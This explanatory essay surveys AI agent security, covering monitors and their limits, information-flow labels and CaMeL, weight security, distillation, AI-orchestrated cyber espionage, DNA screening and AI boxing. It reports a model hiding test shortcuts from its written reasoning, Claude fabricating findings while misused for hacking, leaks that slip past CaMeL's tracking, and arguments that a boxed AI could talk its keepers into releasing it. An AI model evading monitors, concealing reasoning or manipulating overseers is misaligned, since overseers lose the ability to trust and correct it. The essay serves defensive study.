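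Ravindran and Deochake conclude that combinations of calls, rather than single calls, are the hard part of checking an agent as it runs. Their results fit this, but the benchmark is small and they designed the scenarios alongside the rules. The perfect scores therefore show that the rules work as intended, but are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar tools or longer workflows. Such rules also take work to write for each new setting. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests a similar defence on AgentDojo, needed a separate set of forbidden combinations for each of that benchmark's domains.

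### What a single run can show

Better rules about earlier steps still have a limit. Schneider worked out this limit for any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protections do. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

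Let S be the set of all runs a system can produce, and let p be a test that accepts or rejects one run. Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy amounts to "p accepts every run in S". If p rejects an unfinished run, it must also reject every way of continuing it, because a monitor cannot wait to see whether things improve. And if p rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. In plain words, they say that some bad thing never happens. (Even some safety properties are beyond such monitors.)

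Access control is a safety property because the bad thing it rules out is a forbidden operation. "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, because a wait that hasn't ended yet still might. "Nobody waits longer than a minute" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation once the minute is up.

No test on a single run can express an information flow policy, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent in another run, where the secret was different. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which also rules out some runs that leak nothing. The ban on sending after reading is one such policy.

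Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of policies that concern several runs at once. They call the record of one run a trace. If T is the set of traces a system can produce, the two kinds of policy are:

- A trace property P is a set of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P.
- A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H.

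For example, "the average response time in each run is under a second" is a trace property because each run passes or fails by itself, but "the average over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Noninterference, a classic secrecy policy, is also a hyperproperty. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without that access can observe.

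For some of these policies, blocking runs can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so either output is possible whatever the secret is. If a restriction removes the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never violates one.

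Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety when a fixed number of runs, k, is enough to demonstrate any violation of it. Their example is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs. With three shares, three runs that each release a different share together prove a violation, though each run looks acceptable alone. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that an analyst can verify a k-safety policy by checking an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of k copies of the original running side by side.

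### The calendar assistant

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this theory to AI agents. Their main example is an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. It may tell others when its user is free or busy, but the reasons for the busy periods must not affect what it discloses. Consider two runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free and busy slots | Same as in run B | Same as in run A |
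| Reason for one busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

Both offered slots are free, and every action in both runs passes its check. But if the reason caused the assistant to offer a different slot, someone who knows how it chooses could learn about the interview from the offer. The choice of slot carries information in the same way as the last cent on Lampson's bill.

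Pandey and colleagues state the purpose condition for a set of runs S. For every pair of runs t and t′ in S:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context that the agent can read. D picks out the part of that context the purpose allows the agent to use, in this case whether each slot is free. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the aspects that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers and to whom. So if two runs match in everything the agent may take into account, they must also match in what it discloses.

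A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this condition. To prove this theorem, take any single run t and let it be the whole set S. The condition then compares what t discloses only with itself, so it holds, and an alarm about t would be false. The monitor must therefore accept every run, including both runs of a leaking pair.

The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definition of a false alarm. An alarm about run B counts as false even if the assistant really leaks, because a harmless assistant could also have produced run B. This is the same indistinguishability argument, except that the missing information is in another run rather than at another layer.

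The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pandey and colleagues sort violations into eight classes, involving matters such as the user's intent, consent and delegated authority. A single-run monitor with enough information can catch seven of them, though it can't catch one of those seven without some false alarms. The theorem covers the remaining class, and it doesn't rule out a monitor that is sometimes wrong. For example, a monitor could stop the leak by blocking every message after the assistant has read the reasons, but this would also prevent most of the scheduling.

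A company that can't accept false alarms has to compare runs, either live or in an offline audit that varies the hidden reasons. Comparison gives only statistical evidence about real agents, because a language model may offer different slots by chance. Prevention may be easier, since the reasons can't influence the choice if the part of the assistant that chooses the slot receives only the free and busy times. This resembles Lampson's masking, and Pandey and colleagues note that it requires an extra run and loses any legitimate benefit from the hidden context. For instance, an assistant that doesn't know which appointments are flexible may choose worse times.

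### Tests with judges and live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the calendar leak, using ten scenarios three times each. When the judges had to approve each action separately, eight never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3 of 30, but it also blocked 1 of 30 harmless runs. All nine blocked an openly unauthorised forwarding of data every time, so they were not simply lenient.

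When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. A judge can receive the necessary information and still fail to use it, as in Ray's test with the source of an instruction.

Another experiment tested a failure that a single-run monitor can catch. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but in 22 of 60 runs together they exceeded the limit. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that tracked the total prevented every such failure and blocked none of the harmless runs in two control groups of 60. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

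The 22 failures are therefore evidence for giving monitors a memory. They say nothing about how often agents violate the purpose condition.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no failures of any class in a separate audit. It refused an injected instruction to forward data in all 10 runs, stayed within the user's consent in another 10, and leaked nothing in 80 runs of the scheduling test. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent for each set of 10 runs and 3.7 percent for the scheduling test.

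The leak that the scheduling audit first seemed to find was a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues read the raw outputs and found that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a difference in wording that happened to occur between them. An auditor who compares runs has to decide which differences matter, and a poor choice can cause false alarms as well as hide leaks.

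### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control is more selective than a ban on sending after reading. The system labels data by its source or sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as programs use the data, and checks them wherever the data could leave or cause an action. A confidentiality label restricts who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how far the system may trust it. In the opening example, a message containing text from the private file would carry the file's confidentiality label, so the system would not send it to an outsider. The system would still send a message based on the public price list.

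When a program combines two values, the result normally takes the stricter of their restrictions. *SPA* (2026) proposes a system with this rule for agents that keep information between requests, and applies the rule to decisions as well. If a program sends "please call me" only when a confidential account balance is high, the message is confidential even though its wording is fixed, because it reveals that the balance is high.

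The rule is cautious because a label stays on a result even when the result reveals nothing, so systems need exceptions. Declassification releases specified confidential information, such as a department's total salary bill without the individual salaries. Endorsement lets a program treat specified untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because it processes all its inputs together. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reduces this problem by dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program.

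### How CaMeL separates planning from data

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Priya. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which can run only a restricted form of Python, starts the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never reads the email.
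3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter records where the date came from and which other values depend on it.
5. Before the program sends the message, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows this data to go to this recipient.

An instruction in the email to send contracts to an outsider can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return a value. The supplier could still cause harm by making that value wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can do damage through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instructions. The label on the date would show that it came from an untrusted email, but not that it was false.

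The privileged model writes the program before any tool has run, so it needs a description of each tool's output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit this information, and that both it and the original CaMeL evaluation had to add it. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple prompts or filters, because one task can involve writing a program, correcting its errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

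AgentDojo shows some of these drawbacks because it measures how many of the user's tasks an agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL's published results on the benchmark as strong, but also reports that turning on its policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks. Steps 1 to 3 work without those checks, but step 5 needs them, so a company that turned them off to get more work done would lose CaMeL's control over where data goes.

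### Leaks in the tracking, and later designs

Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to get past CaMeL's tracking. One depends on a step the program skips. For example, a program might start with two switches, A and B, both on. If a secret bank balance is high, the program turns A off. If A is still on, it turns B off. At the end, it sends a fixed message if B is on.

When the balance is high, A goes off and B stays on, so the program sends the message. When the balance is low, A stays on and B goes off, so it sends nothing. Whether the message is sent reveals whether the balance is high. But CaMeL raises the label on a switch only when the program changes it. In the high-balance run the program never changes B, so B keeps its public label and the check lets the message through. The evidence of the leak is again in a run that did not happen, here the low-balance run, where the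 program does change B. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak for decades.

The other leak comes from outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside a loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks information through that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. One bit may be tolerable, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

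Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They gave machine-checked proofs that protected inputs cannot influence what an observer learns, except through whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that sound tracking need not halve an agent's usefulness, though the comparison covers only the benchmark's banking tasks.

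Other projects extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers several agents working together. According to Zhou and Zhang, its design sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so that data from one agent never reaches the next agent's planner as an instruction. CaMeL's policies apply at particular moments, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about whole runs, including rules that something must eventually happen, such as deleting a temporary copy. A monitor of Schneider's kind could not enforce a rule of that last type, but CaMeL's plan is a written program that can be analysed before it runs, and Schneider's limit doesn't apply to such analysis.

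None of this addresses the calendar leak. Pandey and colleagues rated six agent defences from their published designs, without running the code. They credited CaMeL with catching five of the eight classes and Fides, a system from Microsoft researchers, with catching seven. None of the six compares runs, so all miss violations of the purpose condition.

### Label explosion

Many agents have no separate planner, so a single model reads everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption then is that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. If an agent reads a salary table and then a stranger's email, everything it writes afterward must be treated as both confidential and untrusted, even a request to book a room. Such labels never relax by themselves. In *APPA* (2026), for example, each new value can keep or tighten the restrictions on a run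 but never loosen them.

The paper calls this label explosion, and others call it label creep. Once every output has every label, the check can no longer use the labels to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, just as the network filter can't when it has only a host name.

One response is to label each item in an agent's memory separately instead of giving the whole session a single label. *AgentKernel* compares the two approaches. The session label is safe but makes an interactive agent impractical. Item labels are much more usable, but an attacker can write text that obscures which source an item came from, and the item may then get too lenient a label.

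Another response is to find out which inputs influenced an answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced Fides, describes a method that identifies these messages and has the model write the answer again from them alone. The new answer is about as useful as the original and needs only the labels of the messages it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests going further, by removing an input to measure how the agent's actions change or by tracing information inside the model, but presents both as research problems.

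A company can also divide the work among several agents, so that the one that reads salaries is not the one that books rooms. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with randomly generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls in most of the experiments. An agent that handled sensitive data, even just to pass it on, was counted as exposed for the rest of the task. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent already exposed to it.

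Direct connections between agents helped because no intermediate agent picked up a label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout. Keeping the sensitive tools together in a few agents reduced the loss, and so did using more agents. But connecting every pair directly takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and the company has to monitor each link.

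Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace declassification. The simulation contained no language model, and its rules never let a label become less restrictive, so the size of the loss in real work is unknown. The conclusion is still hard to avoid, because if a task is to write a report from confidential records for an outside partner, no arrangement of agents will make the report public.

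Somebody therefore has to decide which exceptions to allow. Letting very short answers through because they can't carry much information can still be dangerous. Fides offers an option like this for values such as yes or no, though Garby and colleagues note that its own evaluation leaves the option off. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one-bit answer decides whether the whole draft leaves the company, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to approve it.

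## Guarding the model when the harm happens outside it

Sandboxes, credential checks and labels work only where somebody has installed them. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on any suitable hardware without those controls, so AI developers put a lot of effort into protecting the weights.

### What weight security prevents

A developer that sells access to a model through an API trains the model so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, classifiers screen requests and answers, and investigators ban accounts. Someone who steals a copy of the model avoids the classifiers and investigators, and can weaken the trained refusals with further training.

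As long as the weights stay secret, everyone has to use the model through the developer's service, where the classifiers can check each request. Weight security therefore prevents people from bypassing the classifiers, but it doesn't improve them. The network rule that lets only the gym's booking software connect to its database has the same limitation.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for this protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Their five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to increasingly capable attackers.

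| Level | Attackers that the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the report covers 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could use each. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

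No public source gives the labs' current levels on this scale, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which includes stronger protection for the weights, mainly against non-state attackers. The top level still seems to be a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write down its requirements, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by RAND's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach it.

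The EU and California ask for security in more general terms, and neither requires one of RAND's levels. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

A thief may also not need the weights, and could instead steal the methods and know-how that make models better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A company can't isolate it the way it can isolate a file, so RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for it.

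Even SL5 would leave the API open to customers, since the developer means them to use it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts x and collects the answers y. It then adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

−Σ log q_θ(y | x)

where q_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that prompt. The sum falls as the student becomes better at imitating the teacher. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so the distiller never has to steal them. In a variant, the teacher grades the student's answers instead of supplying its own.

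Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about competitors that distil those models without permission. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* explains that the distiller uses legitimate access to the model. In Lampson's terms, the answers leave through a legitimate channel, because the API exists to deliver them.

The reported scale grew quickly during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

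| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

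Other American developers report the same practice. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, and wrote that its systems recognised the attack in real time. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, saw a memo in which OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

These figures come from the companies making the accusations, and outsiders can't check how they attributed the accounts. The totals aren't counts of training examples, since Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

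A check on one account would have found little evidence of extraction. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators of about 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a programmer with a coding agent could easily make more. On the campaign's busiest day, however, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 each.

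The prompts may look ordinary too. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. As with the calendar assistant, the evidence comes from comparing runs, which the developer can do here because all the accounts are on its own service.

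Comparing accounts works less well when the requests come from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, returned the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Over one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from resellers that had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

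The people who wrote those requests wanted the answers for their own work. The exchanges became distillation only when somebody later trained a model on them, on computers outside Anthropic's control. The requests themselves look the same as an ordinary customer's. Anthropic can still look for false identities and stolen payment cards, but those are signs of fraud, and an honest reseller's account might show neither.

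Filtering by subject, such as blocking questions about biological weapons or hacking, has a similar weakness. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous capabilities in these areas even if the collected exchanges contain little about them, because the model also picks up general reasoning ability.

Anthropic therefore also now has Claude return a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the full text. This is a partial version of Lampson's masking, since it limits what the channel can carry without requiring Anthropic to decide which customers are honest. Some of the accused developers found ways to recover the fuller reasoning anyway, and Anthropic is tightening the API again. The change also makes it harder for honest customers to monitor their own agents' reasoning, because they too receive only the summary.

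A stronger safeguard on one model can also shift misuse to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Views differ on how much harm distillation does. Google treats it mainly as theft of intellectual property and writes that it does not typically put average users at risk. The US government is more worried. In an April 2026 White House memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols.

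Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. This is clearly true of the classifiers and account bans, which run on Anthropic's own service. It is less certain for trained refusals, because the distilled model can learn to refuse if its training data include refusals. The distilled model's developer can also add safeguards, but Anthropic cannot make the developer do so.

### Customers who misuse the model

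Someone who wants to use a model for harm can open an account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that did this with Claude Code. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few.

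The group built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or sorting stolen data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked the whole operation, while each instance received only its own job. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in and deciding which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

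These figures come from Anthropic, whose account contains no technical indicators that other investigators could use to check them. The account also describes a less capable attacker than the percentages suggest. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results.

Each job looked legitimate in isolation. Companies hire specialists to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems and involve the same scans and password attempts. The target's consent is what distinguishes a test from a crime. Claude had only the operators' word that the targets had consented, and checking a single request would have provided no further evidence.

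Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because of its sustained activity. It then spent ten days mapping what had happened while banning accounts and notifying victims. A longer record helped, as it does for a monitor that tracks a sequence of tool calls, but some break-ins had already succeeded.

The weights stayed under Anthropic's control throughout. One benefit was that Anthropic could cut off the accounts as it found them, which it couldn't have done if the group had been running a stolen copy.

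Anthropic reports that every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals, now uses the method. A separate Anthropic study covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Both reports describe only the misuse that Anthropic detected. In one criminal operation, attackers stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the requests came from a real customer's account.

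Developers can reduce the problem by vetting customers as well as checking requests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among its safeguards. Such programmes generally give vetted organisations abilities that a developer withholds from everyone else. Through vetting, the developer learns who is making a request, but not whether the company being scanned has agreed to the scan. A dishonest employee at a vetted firm could therefore still attack a company that has not agreed.

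### Penalising what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. It sometimes reveals an intention that isn't apparent in the action. It might have shown little in the espionage campaign, since Claude had accepted the story that the work was defensive testing. But it can be useful when the model itself is looking for an improper shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program.

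A developer that finds such reasoning may be tempted to train the model to stop writing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why Google does not do this, using a training run that did so by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also penalized the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's full report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

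A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. If the 26 percent rise is a rise in the number of shortcuts, a model that took 1,000 of them in a given period at the start would have taken 1,260 in the same length of time by the end. The number mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to 801, while the number left out would have risen from 112 to 459. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement, although the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many out of its reasoning.

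Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was not based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both runs were small, and the penalised run did not contribute to a production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

The penalty applied to the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning changed. The shortcuts were in the solutions, and a better test of the program could have caught them even if the model never mentioned them. Monitoring the reasoning without training on it avoids this pressure on what the model writes, but the monitor still has nothing else to act on.

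### When the developer releases the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Customers can then run a model without sending private data to another company, and researchers can study or adapt it. Securing these weights against theft serves no purpose, because anyone can already get them.

The developer may also offer the same model through an API with classifiers and account bans, but those safeguards apply only to people who use the API. If a customer banned for planning a fraud has a downloaded copy, the ban doesn't affect what that copy will do, and the developer receives no record of later requests.

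When Anthropic finds a weakness in a service it runs, it can change the software for every customer at once. A developer that finds a weakness in an open model can publish a safer version, but it can't withdraw the copies that people already have. People who download the model can also remove any safety filter supplied with it, or train the model further until it refuses less.

Distillation can link the two cases. If a developer trains a student on a closed model's answers and then releases the student's weights, people can use abilities that were previously available only through a monitored API without that monitoring. Anthropic warns that such capabilities could then spread beyond any single government's control. This can matter even if the student is less capable than its teacher, though how much depends on what the student can do.

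With open weights, protection therefore depends more on controls that work regardless of which model somebody used. A bank can examine a payment, and a software company can repair the flaw an attacker would exploit. For some biological risks, the company that makes the DNA is an important control.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to match a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies screen orders for sequences that could be dangerous, such as those that encode certain toxins or parts of viruses. Software compares each order with a collection of known sequences, and staff can examine a close match and ask who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

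This check is much closer to the harm than a chatbot filter is, because a design on a computer can't poison anyone until somebody makes it. The software screens the order whether the sequence came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so a customer can't get past it by stealing a model's weights or writing a persuasive prompt.

But the software compares sequences, while the danger comes from what the protein does. Comparing sequences usually works for natural proteins, because close relatives tend to have similar sequences and similar functions. AI design tools make this less reliable, because they can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that may still work like the originals.

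In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers. They ran the sequences through four screening programs.

The programs' results varied widely, and one flagged fewer than a quarter of the redesigned sequences. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the suppliers to update the software. The updated programs detected, on average, about 97 percent of the sequences that the researchers judged most likely to keep their function.

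The 97 percent applies only to that group, which the researchers chose using computer predictions, without making the proteins. Some of the sequences the programs missed would probably not have worked, so the earlier detection rates somewhat overstate the danger. The study measures how well the software recognises redesigned sequences, not how easily someone could make a weapon.

The mismatch here is between a protein's sequence and its function. When tested, the software correctly compared orders with the sequences it had, but for some redesigned proteins that comparison could not distinguish a dangerous order from a harmless one. The update helped by letting the programs detect more distant resemblances. Loosening the match further would catch more of the remaining 3 percent, but it would also flag more harmless orders, which someone at the company would have to review.

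Screening also protects only against orders that pass through it. A company that doesn't screen leaves a way around even perfect software.

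## Boxing an AI that can still talk to people

An AI with no tools, credentials or network connection can still answer questions, and people may act on its answers. Researchers argued about this case for years before companies sold agents. Most of them were thinking of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, and asked whether its makers could keep it safe by sealing it in a box.

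### The box and its output

According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided boxing into physical and informational containment. Physical containment isolates the hardware, for example by keeping it in a locked room, without a network cable, or inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Informational containment limits what the AI can learn about the outside world and what it can send there. Even with flawless physical containment, an AI might still show people text on a screen.

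Much of the debate concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains the attraction, which is that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. The argument against boxing starts from the same fact:

1. A box is useful only if people learn something from the AI inside it.
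2. People who learn something may act on it.
3. The AI at least partly determines what they learn.
4. The AI can therefore affect the world through them, and an AI that could predict people well enough could produce answers that lead them to do harm.

A stricter design puts the AI in a simulated world and lets people only watch. Information still gets out, because people learn from what they see. A simulation that nobody could observe would be safe, but nobody would have a reason to build it. The designers could also keep out information about people, so that the AI would have little basis for predicting them. Today's language models already fail that condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

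The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on what a particular AI can do and tends to do, so it establishes only a possibility. It also covers two different outcomes. The AI might persuade someone to open the box, or someone might act on a harmful answer while the box stays shut.

Suppose an engineer at a waterworks asks a boxed AI for a chemical dosing schedule and types the numbers into the control system. A safe schedule and a dangerous one would both appear as a column of numbers, and nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the box. The AI's answer is what Lampson called a legitimate channel. The engineer has authority over the pumps and is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

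### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tested the claim that a determined person could keep refusing to let an AI out. He played the AI and a sceptic played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they didn't release him, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums and, by his own account, won one and lost two.

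The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in those games. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and the release counts only if it is made knowingly.

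Neither player may reveal what happened in the chat unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking why it worked. A gatekeeper might have let the AI out to draw attention to the danger, or because of something a real AI couldn't use. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

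The stakes were also tiny, since a gatekeeper who gave in lost only $10 or $20. But Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine giving in, so he wasn't choosing easy opponents. If even one of those releases was sincere, it disproves the claim that no such person could ever change their mind, though it doesn't show how often this would happen.

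Later games by other people don't establish how often the AI player wins either, because the players chose to take part and to publish, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing both roles, calls winning as the AI "ridiculously easy", and proposes changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss from the Gatekeeper's side.

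One rule limits the experiments more than their small number does. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides to release it, so it doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts the blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore tests only whether the AI can talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. A gatekeeper could win by refusing for two hours and then, in the situation the game represents, build the machine.

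### Shorter answers

An obvious fix is to limit how much the AI can say. There are 2ᵇ possible answers of b bits, and kⁿ possible answers of n characters from an alphabet of k symbols. The last row below assumes an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

| Longest answer | Possible messages | Example of a use | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | Whether a proposed bridge would hold | Reasons, and any idea the user didn't already have |
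| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | One compound from a list of a million | How to make the compound, and why it should work |
| 1,000 characters | about 10¹⁴³¹ | A short explanation or recipe | Long proofs and detailed designs |

Twenty bits can encode only about four letters of free text. Most possible 1,000-character messages are gibberish, but if English carries about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, about 10³⁰¹ of them are readable. No one could review all of those in advance and remove the dangerous ones.

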